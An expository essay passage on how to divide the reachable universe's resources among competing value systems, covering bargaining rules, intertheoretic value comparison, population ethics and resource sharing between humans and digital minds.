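The minimum-share condition also describes only what is possible. It assumes that the holders of each value system put their matter to the best use they know of, which Moorhouse and MacAskill argue would be very demanding. They expect the best uses of matter to be far better than nearly all the others, just as the best-selling books outsell most books many times over. If a civilisation devoted all the matter to a linear value but used it at 40% of the possible efficiency, the future would not be mostly great even by that value's standards.

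Finally, adding up shares treats matter as interchangeable, but some value systems want a particular piece of it. *Stratified Utopia* concedes this in a reply to a critic. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make way for it. Each side's minimum share is a few hectares, so the sum is far below 1, but they can't both have what they want because they want the same site.

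### Four rules for choosing a division

When the minimum shares don't fit, someone has to get less than their minimum, and we need a rule for deciding who. The framework of communities doesn't include one. Bader imagines a community that would collapse if one reluctant member left. Forcing that person to stay would let many others live in their utopia. To decide whether forcing them to stay or letting them leave is closer to utopia, we have to weigh one person's preferences against other people's, and the framework has no method for doing that.

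Nozick mentions in a footnote that "the best possible world" is ambiguous. It could mean the society in which things turn out best, or the one with the best-designed institutions, which might give up some of the best outcomes to guard against disaster. He doubts that anyone's idea of utopia is precise enough to settle this. The phrase is similarly ambiguous when the outcome is certain and the only question is how to divide the finite matter.

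The simplest rule is the **weighted sum**, which multiplies each value system's satisfaction level by a weight, adds the results, and picks the division with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for it in 1955. He showed that if individuals and society all rank gambles consistently, and society is indifferent whenever all the individuals are, then society's ranking must be a weighted sum of theirs. His theorem doesn't determine the weights.

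When two values are linear, a small difference in their weights can decide the whole allocation. Suppose bliss has a weight of 0.51 and knowledge 0.49. An even split scores 0.50, while giving everything to bliss scores 0.51, more than any other division. The rule therefore leaves knowledge with nothing to gain 0.01. Swapping the weights gives knowledge everything. If the weights are exactly equal, every division that uses all the matter scores 0.50, so the rule doesn't favor any of them.

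One could instead **raise the satisfaction of the worst-off value** as high as possible. With two linear values, this gives each half of the matter, because any other division leaves one value's satisfaction below 0.5. The rule is usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls, though he applied it to people's income and opportunities, not to how satisfied their moral theories were.

The other two rules come from bargaining theory, and both start from a fallback, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. John Nash's 1950 rule selects the division that maximises the *product* of the sides' gains over the fallback. If the fallback is nothing for either side, an even split of the matter scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A 60–40 split scores 0.24, a 90–10 split scores 0.09, and giving everything to one side scores 0. So the **Nash** rule divides the matter equally. In the weighted version,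 weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give bliss 51% of the matter and knowledge 49%, so a small difference in weights doesn't cause the same abrupt shift here.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975 because, under Nash's rule, one side can lose out when its opportunities improve. Under the **Kalai–Smorodinsky** rule, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its fallback, and that fraction is as large as possible. For two linear values with nothing to fall back on, each again gets half.

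A different fallback changes the bargain. If bliss would have 0.4 without an agreement and knowledge 0.1, both bargaining rules split the remaining 0.5 evenly, so bliss ends up with 0.65 and knowledge with 0.35. The rules take the fallback as given, but in practice it depends on power.

The three rules that produced equal splits, unlike the weighted sum, give different results from one another once the curves differ. In the table below, bliss shares the matter with three different partners. The weights are equal, the fallback is nothing for both, and each cell gives the level of bliss and then the level of its partner.

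| Partner of bliss | Weighted sum | Raise the worst-off | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, *s* | any split | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| A value with √*s* | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.67, 0.58 | 0.62, 0.62 |
| A satiable value, *c* = 0.001 | 0.993, 0.999 | 0.995, 0.995 | 0.993, 0.999 | 0.995, 0.995 |

The square-root value does worst under the weighted sum because it gains a lot from its first quarter of the matter, but bliss gains more from each unit after that. A small change in the weights no longer has a drastic effect. Weights of 0.51 for bliss and 0.49 for the square-root value move their satisfaction only to 0.77 and 0.48. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the same results as raising the worst-off throughout the table because each value could gain a full 1 from a fallback of 0. With unequal fallbacks, the two rules would differ.

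When bliss is paired with the satiable value, the choice of rule hardly matters. The satiable value does well even under the weighted sum, because its first few units of matter add so much. It still reaches 0.9 when bliss has a hundred times its weight, and it gets nothing only when its weight is a thousandth of bliss's or less.

*Stratified Utopia* works through a case in which the two sides want different kinds of matter. One side cares 100 times as much about matter near Earth as about matter far away, and the other has the opposite priorities. If they split both kinds equally, each scores 50.5. If one takes everything near and the other takes everything far, each scores 100. Both bargaining rules lead to this second division, as does raising the worst-off. The weighted sum does too, unless one side's weight is at least about 100 times the other's. The rules' results differ most when two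 values call for different uses of the same matter.

### Putting different values on one scale

The weighted sum and the rule of raising the worst-off both compare levels of satisfaction across value systems, although each system's level is measured only by its own standards.

Suppose we had scored knowledge from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. The knowledge value's ranking of worlds and gambles would be the same. But with equal weights, the weighted sum would give all the matter to knowledge, since each unit of matter adds ten times as many points there. Raising the worst-off would give bliss 91% of the matter, because knowledge needs only 9% to match it in points. The Nash rule would still split the matter evenly, since multiplying one side's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves their order unchanged. The Kalai–Smorodinsky result wouldn't change either, because it uses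 fractions of each side's own maximum.

The same problem comes up within a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. A natural approach is to weight each theory by one's confidence in it and maximise the weighted sum, but this requires a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian theories. Value has no limits in the first, both an upper and a lower limit in the second, and only an upper limit in the third.

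| Future | No limits | Limited above and below | Limited above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average score of common-sense utopia is 0.53. So this person should consider it as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction, even though common-sense utopia is nearly worthless under one of the three theories.

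The figure of 0.53 depends on scoring extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 in every column, which assumes that the same amount is at stake between them under all three theories. We could just as well assume that the gap between the *worst* feasible future and the best is the same size under all three. With the current scores, that gap is 2 points in each of the first two columns and 10,001 in the last, so equalizing it gives the last column almost no weight. Common-sense utopia is then worth only a 40% chance of the best feasible future. Someone who could choose between common-sense utopia and a coin flip between the best future and extinction would take the utopia under the first assumption and the coin flip under the second.

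Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the theories in pairs. The theory with no limits and the theory with only an upper limit treat bad things identically, so it seems reasonable to score the worst feasible future as equally bad on both. This requires multiplying the whole first column by 10,000. The two theories with an upper limit seem to agree about good futures, so their columns can stay as they are. On the table's numbers, the best feasible future now totals 10,002 points and common-sense utopia 2.6, so common-sense utopia is worth about a 0.026% chance of the best feasible future.

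These differences can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we score eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, the table's numbers give these results:

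| What the theories agree on | Common-sense utopia is worth this chance of the best future | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and best | 53% | Cautious, by a huge margin |
| Gap between worst and best | 40% | Ambitious, slightly |
| Pair-by-pair comparison | 0.026% | Ambitious, about ten times as good |

Under the first assumption, the ambitious plan is much worse than extinction, because a 10% chance of −10,000 outweighs everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a statistical method, which scales the theories so that their scores vary equally across a range of possible outcomes. By this method, the cautious plan scores slightly higher than the ambitious one.

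They reject, with good reason, the methods that fix the scale by the best or worst feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. For a theory that sets no upper limit on value, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If we still score that future at 1, every familiar good shrinks by the same factor on the theory's scale. The theory then loses nearly all its influence over ordinary choices because the universe turned out to be bigger, which seems absurd.

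The satisfaction scale used here has the same defect if used this way. It sets level 1 at the best a value system could do with all the matter, which makes the stakes equal for every value system by definition. That is fine when we only want to know how close each one gets to its own ideal. But an equally weighted sum of satisfaction levels isn't neutral, because it assumes that losing the whole universe is exactly as bad for the living-people value as for the bliss value.

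Moorhouse and MacAskill are reluctant to draw strong conclusions, but they note that the two methods they find most plausible both give the unlimited theory higher stakes than the limited ones in choices between good futures. A weighted sum would then favour values that need more resources. The living-people value would probably still do well, because it needs so little. On the curve used earlier, it would be 99.8% satisfied even if its weight were only 10⁻²⁰ of the weight of bliss. Bliss and knowledge have no such protection, and the weighted sum could give everything to either of them, depending on a conversion rate that nobody knows how to set.

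Acting on whichever theory seems most likely to be true requires no common scale. But *Stratified Utopia* points out that someone with 51% confidence in a resource-hungry value would then give it all the resources, leaving the living-people value without even its one star.

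## Which views in population ethics keep asking for more matter

Someone with a comfortable home, close friends and a long, healthy life would have little use for a second galaxy. But even if a moral theory holds that only lives like this one have value, achieving the best outcome may still require every galaxy in reach, because matter can also support more people. How much matter is required depends mainly on how the theory counts additional people. *Population Ethics* describes its field as the study of moral problems that arise when our actions affect who is born, how many people there are and how good their lives are.

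### Unlimited demand from easily satisfied people

Suppose *n* people share *R* units of matter equally, so that each has *c* = *R*/*n*. Let each person's welfare, or how good their life is for them, be ln(*c*/*c*₀). Someone with *c*₀ has welfare 0, a life that is neither good nor bad for them. Every doubling of a person's share adds the same 0.69, so an extra unit of matter helps them less the more they already have. Going from one million *c*₀ to two million helps no more than going from one *c*₀ to two.

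The *total view* ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, which here is

*W* = *n* × ln(*R* / (*n c*₀))

An additional person contributes their own welfare but also takes matter from everybody else. Each of the others loses about one part in *n* of their share, which costs them 1/*n* in welfare, so their losses add up to 1. In symbols,

d*W*/d*n* = ln(*R* / (*n c*₀)) − 1

The total rises as people are added, as long as each person's welfare is above 1, and it peaks when their welfare equals 1. At that point everyone has *e* × *c*₀, about 2.7 times the break-even amount. The best population is *R*/(*e c*₀), and since each person's welfare is 1, the best total is the same number. Both are proportional to *R*, so if the matter doubles, the best response is to create twice as many people, each as well off as before.

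The same result holds if welfare follows some curve *u*(*c*) other than the logarithm. If *R*/*c* people each have *c*, their total welfare is *R* × *u*(*c*)/*c*. The best share maximizes *u*(*c*)/*c*, the welfare per unit of matter, so it doesn't depend on *R*. The highest total is therefore a constant times *R*, even if each person's welfare has a fixed ceiling.

A *critical-level view* subtracts some positive level *k* from each person's welfare before adding up the total. The value of a population is then *n* × (ln(*R* / (*n c*₀)) − *k*). By the same steps, the best share is *e*^(1+*k*) × *c*₀ and the best value is *R* / (*e*^(1+*k*) *c*₀). A higher *k* makes the best population smaller and better off, but the best value is still proportional to *R*.

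The *average view* ranks populations by average welfare. With a fixed stock of matter, fewer people always means a higher average, so the smallest possible population is best. If that is one person, the best average is ln(*R*/*c*₀), which grows only logarithmically with *R*.

The *person-affecting view* discussed here counts only people who already exist. Their number is fixed, so their total welfare also grows logarithmically with the stock. The table compares the four views for stocks of 1,000 and 2,000 times *c*₀, with a critical level of 1 and ten existing people.

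| View | Best population with 1,000 | Value | Best population with 2,000 | Value | First value as a fraction of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 368 | 368 | 736 | 736 | 0.50 |
| Critical-level | 135 | 135 | 271 | 271 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1 | 6.9 | 1 | 7.6 | 0.91 |
| Person-affecting | 10 | 46 | 10 | 53 | 0.87 |

The people are the same in every row. On the average view, extra matter adds little value here only because one person's welfare grows so slowly with more matter. If some being's welfare grew in proportion to its matter, value would grow linearly on the average view too.

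### What an empty galaxy costs on each view

On the total view, leaving a galaxy empty forfeits all the good lives it could have supported. Bostrom assumed that an average star could sustain about ten billion people. If we treat a ten-billionth of a star as the break-even share, the formula gives a best population of about 4 × 10³¹ for the 10²² stars within reach.

*Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares people who would keep the universe uncrowded to residents who oppose new housing in their neighbourhood. A future they controlled might be a utopia for everyone in it and still lose most of its potential value on the total view. One commenter doubts that self-interest would motivate them, since the Milky Way alone has enough stars to give every living person a solar system. A preference for an untouched universe seems a more likely motive.

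The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit formulated in 1984. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living (Parfit, quoted in Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*). For example, ten billion people with welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Two hundred trillion people with welfare 0.01 have two trillion, so the total view ranks them higher. *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson 2022) stresses that this is a problem for every theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

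Parfit's comparison sets no limit on how much matter the larger population uses. With a fixed stock, the best population in the example above has welfare 1, well above zero. Its welfare would be close to zero only if barely good lives needed disproportionately little matter. *Cosmic NIMBYs* also suggests that digital people who could edit their own desires might choose ones that need little matter to satisfy, such as doing abstract maths and writing poetry with friends. There would then be little conflict between having many people and having happy ones.

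Critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion because lives below the critical level count against a population. An empty galaxy is still a loss on these views if it could have held people above that level. The main objection is that these views can imply it is better to add misery than modest happiness. With a critical level of 1, a hundred people with welfare 0.5 contribute −50, while one person in agony at −40 contributes −41, so on these views it would be better to add the person in agony.

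On the average view, leaving a galaxy empty is no loss unless the people who would have lived there would have been better off than average. This makes the value of new lives depend on people they will never affect. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* describes the standard complaint, known as the Egyptology objection, that whether it is good to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. A theory with this feature is *non-separable*, meaning that facts about the existing population can change which of two additions is better.

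Distant populations also affect how much matter the average view needs. Suppose *N* people elsewhere have average welfare *a*, and we add *n* people with welfare *u*. The average changes by

*n* × (*u* − *a*) / (*N* + *n*)

If *N* is far larger than any population we could create, the denominator barely changes as we add people. The gain is then proportional to *n* × (*u* − *a*), which is the critical-level formula with *a* as the critical level. So the average view is linear in *n* if the universe has enough inhabitants elsewhere.

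On a person-affecting view, leaving a galaxy empty is no loss, since nobody exists who misses out. But if welfare grows logarithmically with matter, satisfying this view takes more matter than satisfying the living-people value in the running example, which requires only that living people have good lives. With welfare measured from the break-even point, the eight billion people now alive would get 53% of their maximum welfare from one average galaxy and 90% from 0.6% of all the matter.

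The usual objection to a view that ignores new happy people is that it seems to have no reason to oppose creating miserable people, since they don't exist yet either. If we amend the view to count new misery but not new happiness, then filling a galaxy with a trillion happy people and one miserable person makes the world worse, and every galaxy should stay empty.

A *bounded view* sets an upper limit on how much value a future can have. Leaving a galaxy empty is therefore a serious loss at first, but almost no loss once the future's value is close to the limit. The objection is that more excellent lives would then also add almost no value, however much they matter to the people living them.

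### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two steps that seem harmless lead to the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming that welfare should be added up. The first starts with ten billion people at welfare 100 and adds a quadrillion people at 0.01, leaving the original people as they are. The new lives are worth living and nobody loses, so the world doesn't seem worse. The second step puts everyone at 0.02. This raises both total and average welfare, the latter from about 0.011, and removes inequality, so it seems to be an improvement. If both judgments are right, the final world is better than the first.

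Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, cite Ng's 1989 proof that any plausible ranking must either imply the Repugnant Conclusion or contradict one of these steps. Some philosophers reject the first step, since adding barely good lives might make a world worse. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that rejecting this step isn't enough to avoid unwelcome conclusions. He proved that any welfarist axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes only by the welfare they contain, implies at least one of three such conclusions if it satisfies three reasonable conditions.

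The conditions are as follows:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
- If adding some people who are worse off than the existing population is bad, adding more people who are worse off still is at least as bad.
- Adding enough excellent lives together with one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same number of barely good lives.

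The first unwelcome conclusion is the Repugnant Conclusion. The second is the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. The third is that a population in which everyone is equally well off can be worse than one of the same size in which welfare is unequal and lower on average.

Arrhenius later weakened the demand to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he proved that no ranking of populations meets all five of these conditions:

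| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better. |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | For some fixed number of people, giving that many excellent lives instead of barely good ones is worth a slight loss to one other person, at any welfare level and whoever else exists. |
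| Non-Elitism | A slight loss to one person at the top is worth accepting if it raises enough people from a lower level to that person's new level. |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Some number of people at some level of suffering would be so bad an addition that adding any number of good lives is at least as good. |
| Weak Quality Addition | For any existing population, there is a group of excellent lives that is at least as good an addition as some number of terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones. |

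The total view violates the last condition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any fixed amount of suffering and any given group of excellent lives. Average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism. A bound on total welfare doesn't help with the Repugnant Conclusion, because rescaling every total to fit under a ceiling keeps the totals in the same order.

How much matter a theory requires is a separate issue from whether it accepts Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level views avoid the conclusion but require as much matter as the total view. A view that puts a low ceiling on total welfare requires little matter, even though it accepts the conclusion.

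The theorems rest on one technical assumption, that we can get from any welfare level to any other in finitely many slight steps. A theory that denies this can hold that an excellent life is worth more than any number of barely good ones, and then satisfy all five conditions. But under that theory we should still create as many excellent lives as matter can support, so every galaxy would be valuable.

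### Why most views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that nearly every plausible moral view sets a very demanding standard for the future. They consider a future in which humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a view *fussy* if that future would be very unlikely (say, below 1%) to be mostly great by the view's standards, and *easygoing* if it would be likely to be. A need for matter can make a view fussy, but so can other features.

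On linear views, how good a future is depends on both how much matter is used and how efficiently it produces value. Each region adds its own value independently at large scales, so the best future repeats the single most efficient arrangement of matter as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history or, on a view that counts only pleasure, a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilisation that used an arrangement 60% as efficient would need 83% of all the matter to reach half the possible value.

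Experiences seem to vary greatly in quality, which is one reason to expect most arrangements of matter to fall far below the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is only weak evidence about matter, because people may misjudge such ratios and the survey didn't cover how much matter an experience takes to produce. A stronger reason is that there are so many possible arrangements, and most of them probably have no value.

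Bounded views are attractive because linear ones imply that extreme gambles are worth taking. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, since common-sense utopia fits within our solar system. A limit on value can reverse this ranking. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a limit makes a view easygoing only if the limit takes a very particular form.

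The most natural limit on value applies to the universe as a whole. But the universe is probably much larger than the part we can see, and may contain vast numbers of other civilisations. If so, humanity can change the total amount of good only slightly, and the value curve is nearly straight over such a small change. Suppose the universe has value *T*/(*T* + *K*), where *T* is the amount of good in it and *K* sets how quickly the value approaches its limit of 1. If others have already produced a million times as much good as we ever could, using half our matter would add at most 50.00003% of the value we could add by using all of it, so the view is linear for practical purposes.

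A limit on the universe's value makes a view linear in practice only if the curve flattens gradually enough. If the universe's value is instead 1 − *e*^(−*T*/*K*), the remaining part of the curve has the same shape however much good exists elsewhere. If *K* is the amount of good that one star can support, our first few stars bring nearly all the value we could still add, and the view is satiable. But everything humanity could do would then add an inconceivably small amount to the universe's value.

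A view could avoid these complications by limiting the value of the difference humanity makes and giving no weight to what happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to caring only about what happens inside one bubble in the ocean, however many others there are. The limit must still be low enough for us to get close to it with the matter within reach.

Views on which our own contribution has diminishing returns have a strange consequence when we don't know what exists elsewhere. Suppose distant civilisations have produced either 0 or 4 units of good, with equal probability. Plan A adds 5 units in both cases. Plan B adds 9 if they have produced 0 and 1 if they have produced 4. Either plan gives the universe an even chance of containing 5 or 9 units. But these views favour plan A, because they rank a certain contribution of 5 above an even chance of 9 or 1. They would still favour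 plan A if plan B added slightly more in both cases, which would raise both of the universe's possible totals under plan B. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this as a major problem, because the views then favour the plan that gives the universe worse prospects.

The remaining choice is how to combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as suffering. A view could apply its limit to each separately and then subtract, or it could subtract the bads from the goods and apply the limit to the result. For illustration, let *x* units of good have a value of *x*/(1 + *x*) and let bads count symmetrically:

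| World | Separate limits | One limit on the net amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Separate limits seem more natural to Moorhouse and MacAskill, but they make the view extremely sensitive to small amounts of bad. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the upper limit, and an equal amount of bad gets more than halfway to the lower one. If a civilisation fills all 10²² stars and uses one part in 10²² for bad things, the same fraction of global wealth ($400 trillion) would be a few millionths of a cent. Yet that is a whole star's worth of bad, so the future isn't mostly great.

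This view is demanding, but it needs little matter. A few stars would bring the value of good things close to its limit, so nobody would have to give up another galaxy for it. But satisfying it also depends on how everyone else uses their matter, because one badly run star anywhere within humanity's reach would ruin the result. The simple model of shares assumes that this never happens.

### The one easygoing view

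The view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find easy to satisfy puts a low upper limit on the value of the difference humanity makes, and combines goods and bads before applying that limit. A mostly good future can then be close to the limit even if it contains a considerable amount of bad. They think this view faces serious objections, starting with the one about plans A and B.

It also lets a tiny change determine nearly all of a future's value. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of bad things and just enough galaxies of good things to balance them exactly. That future is equal in value to extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. It seems implausible that one star among millions of galaxies could make so much difference.

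The view also has trouble with terrible futures. If there is no lower limit on value, the worst future may be far worse than the best one is good. If it is 10,000 times as bad, a one in 10,000 chance of it cancels out a near-certainty of the best future, and the view may imply that extinction is safer. If there is a lower limit, a world already near it can hardly get worse. The view could then favour a coin flip between adding an enormous amount of suffering and adding enough good to make up for the smaller amount of suffering already there.

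If the goods and bads are just people's welfare, the view also ranks worlds exactly as the total view does when outcomes are certain, so it accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. The two views differ only in how they rank gambles, and the satisfaction scale is based on gambles. An advocate of this view would still prefer one more galaxy, but would risk almost nothing to get it.

None of these objections is decisive, because the alternatives also have serious problems. Arrhenius's theorem shows that a theory can meet all five of his conditions only if it denies that every pair of welfare levels is connected by small steps. Moorhouse and MacAskill's survey leaves out views that can't rank every pair of gambles, and it doesn't separately treat person-affecting views, which may be the easiest to satisfy. They make a good case that an impartial view of the whole future is probably fussy, but a weaker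 one that most of what people care about is fussy.

### When similar lives add less and less

The views discussed so far assess populations by people's welfare, regardless of how alike those people are. If some arrangement of matter produces the most welfare, then on the total view we should make endless copies of it. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill drafted from joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, calls this the monoculture problem and proposes a theory on which near-duplicates add less and less value.

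The draft compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives. Homogeneity has just as many people, but all are exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. Many people would prefer Variety, but two standard principles together imply the opposite. Raising everyone else in Variety to the welfare of the best-off person would surely be an improvement. The result would have the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so if only the levels matter, the two are equally good. By these principles, Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety.

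The saturation view arranges all possible types of experience on a map, with similar types close together. An experience with positive welfare illuminates its own location and the area around it. Each location gets brighter at a declining rate as welfare accumulates nearby, and it can never exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*s* − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*s*

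Here *s* ranges over the types, and *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the amounts of positive and negative welfare at or near each type. The function φ turns these amounts into brightness between 0 and 1, and *C* sets how much each location can contribute. The draft illustrates this with a three-by-three grid where φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). Eight cells stand for types with high welfare, which also illuminate the cells next to them. Copies of a single type can illuminate at most six cells, so their total value stays below 6, while the value of a varied world can approach 9.

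The middle cell holds every barely positive experience, and these illuminate only that cell. A world of only barely good experiences therefore never gets above 1, however many it contains, which is how the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Forethought defends the restriction partly by arguing that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely positive forms. A commenter on *The Saturation View* replies that barely good lives might be just as diverse as excellent ones, and calls the restriction an ad hoc mathematical patch. The criticism has some merit, since the draft acknowledges that the structure is there to produce a plausible theory.

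A reader of Forethought's newsletter raises another difficulty. A life can contain every kind of joy along with almost enough pain to cancel it out, so a large and diverse population of such lives could cover the whole map even though each is barely worth living. Forethought accepts this version of the Repugnant Conclusion if the theory counts experiences separately, and MacAskill doesn't find it repugnant.

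The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from the variety that the saturation view values. *The Reified Referent* develops this objection with two people in sealed rooms. In one world, the first person gets a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both get the meal. If the massage and the meal are equally good, neither person has any reason to care which world they are in, but the saturation view ranks the first world higher. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill answers that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that a ban on such claims would also rule out intrinsic value in art or nature. That answer will persuade only people who already believe in values of that kind. He also argues that most people wouldn't want to repeat their best moment forever, even if they could never get bored.

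Suffering is harder to fit into the theory. If the badness of suffering also levels off as more is added, then in a world that already has enough suffering of some kind, adding any amount more of it along with one barely positive life can count as an improvement. Forethought considers very bad worlds the strongest argument against the theory. But if suffering adds up without limit, the theory again has the problem of extreme gambles, this time over bad outcomes.

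The view's need for matter depends on two unsettled numbers: how many types there are and how many copies of each it takes before further copies stop mattering. Forethought suggests that getting close to the maximum might take trillions of trillions (about 10²⁴) of different forms of life or experience. It also supposes, for illustration, that trillions of trillions of trillions of copies (about 10³⁶) might bring one type just over halfway to its limit. Together these imply around 10⁶⁰ experiences. By Bostrom's figure, the stars within reach could support 10³² biological people at once. Even with a hundred million successive generations and a billion distinct experiences per life, that gives only 10⁴⁹ experiences. On these numbers, humanity could never produce more than a tiny fraction of the experiences required, and the saturation view would need about as much matter as the total view.

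If a thousand copies of each type were enough, the view would require 10²⁷ lives, which would need about 10¹⁷ stars. That is one part in 100,000 of the total, so the view would be satiable. The value achieved would still depend heavily on how people used those stars. MacAskill notes that a future full of joyful and highly diverse human lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it contained no inhuman, AI or alien-like forms of life.

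Other civilisations could change the result again. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every type of experience may already exist infinitely many times. Each type would then already contribute all the value it can, so nothing humanity did with its galaxies would add any. Forethought admits that we may well live in such a world. To avoid this result, it prefers to measure value with numbers that allow infinitely small differences, so that one more happy life still makes the world better, if only infinitesimally.

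## Sharing between easily satisfied values and resource-hungry ones

On most impartial theories of a good future, another galaxy would always make the future better, but much of what people want for themselves takes very little matter. This makes a near-utopia by both standards look easy. If the living-people value gets the one star it needs and the bliss value gets all the others, the people now alive can have the good lives they want, and the bliss value gives up one part in 10²² of the stars.

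The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. If each of the eight billion people alive wanted a million stars, more than 99.9999% of the matter would still be left for bliss.

### Humans and super-beneficiaries

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) applies this reasoning to a possible conflict between humans and minds that run on computers. Such a mind could be a *super-beneficiary*, the paper's term for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human. For example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do, fitting thousands of years of experience into one year. Their designers could also leave out boredom and chronic pain.

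Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- **Policy A** gives all resources to humans.
- **Policy B** gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- **Policy C** gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being from them: (A) humans get everything, (B) the digital minds get everything, or (C) the digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. By the standard of total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their total well-being, B is best and C is about 99.99% as good. From an ordinary human perspective A is best, but Shulman and Bostrom think C may be more than 90% as good, because digital minds would make the world astronomically richer. If the resources are the galaxies within reach, the human share in C is two million galaxies, or one for every 4,000 people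 alive.

The utilitarian value is linear in resources, so 99.99% of everything gives it 99.99% of its maximum. The 90% figure for humans is a guess about what they want. If human welfare grows with the logarithm of wealth, as in the earlier model of population ethics, 0.01% of everything would bring the people now alive to only 82% of their maximum, but raising their share to 0.6% would bring them to 90%. The compromise fails only if human wants are also close to linear in resources.

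Policy C also looks good compared with a war in which the winner would get everything and the loser nothing. On Shulman and Bostrom's numbers, the utilitarian side should prefer war to policy C only if its chance of winning is above 99.99%, and the human side only if its chance is above 90%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore recommend making both A and B less likely in order to make C more likely. They would also add measures against mass-producing miserable lives, since humans can thrive without such lives and people of nearly every moral view want to avoid them.

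### Caring at least a little

Someone has to be willing to give up the small share of resources required for easily satisfied values. Bostrom and colleagues call this willingness *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny positive number. In an epsilon-magnanimous future, a wide range of satiable values are satisfied if doing so takes only a minute fraction of all resources.

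Their main illustration is a basic income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth. For 7.6 billion people, this comes to about $304 trillion a year. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. For the income to cost only 5% of output, the economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its size in 2017.

That increase takes only about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six more doublings would take about 210 years. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the economy could double every year or even every month once machines have human-level intelligence.

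In 2017, 5% of world output would have paid each person about $530, or $840 with the price adjustment. After the six doublings, the same share would pay each person $40,000, and after ten more, that income would cost about 0.005% of output. If a poor state gave 0.1% of its output to the rest of the world, it would change little. An extremely rich state could give everybody on Earth an excellent life with 0.1%, so going from nothing to 0.1% would matter much more than going from 0.1% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world, the priority is to avoid a future in which the people in control give nothing.

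They offer three reasons to want this. Many people alive today would prefer such a future, especially those whose modest wants currently go unmet for lack of resources. Whoever is in control should have some doubt about their own values, and accommodating other values fairly would take almost no resources. And most people recognise some duty to be generous, or at least not to be "a complete jerk."

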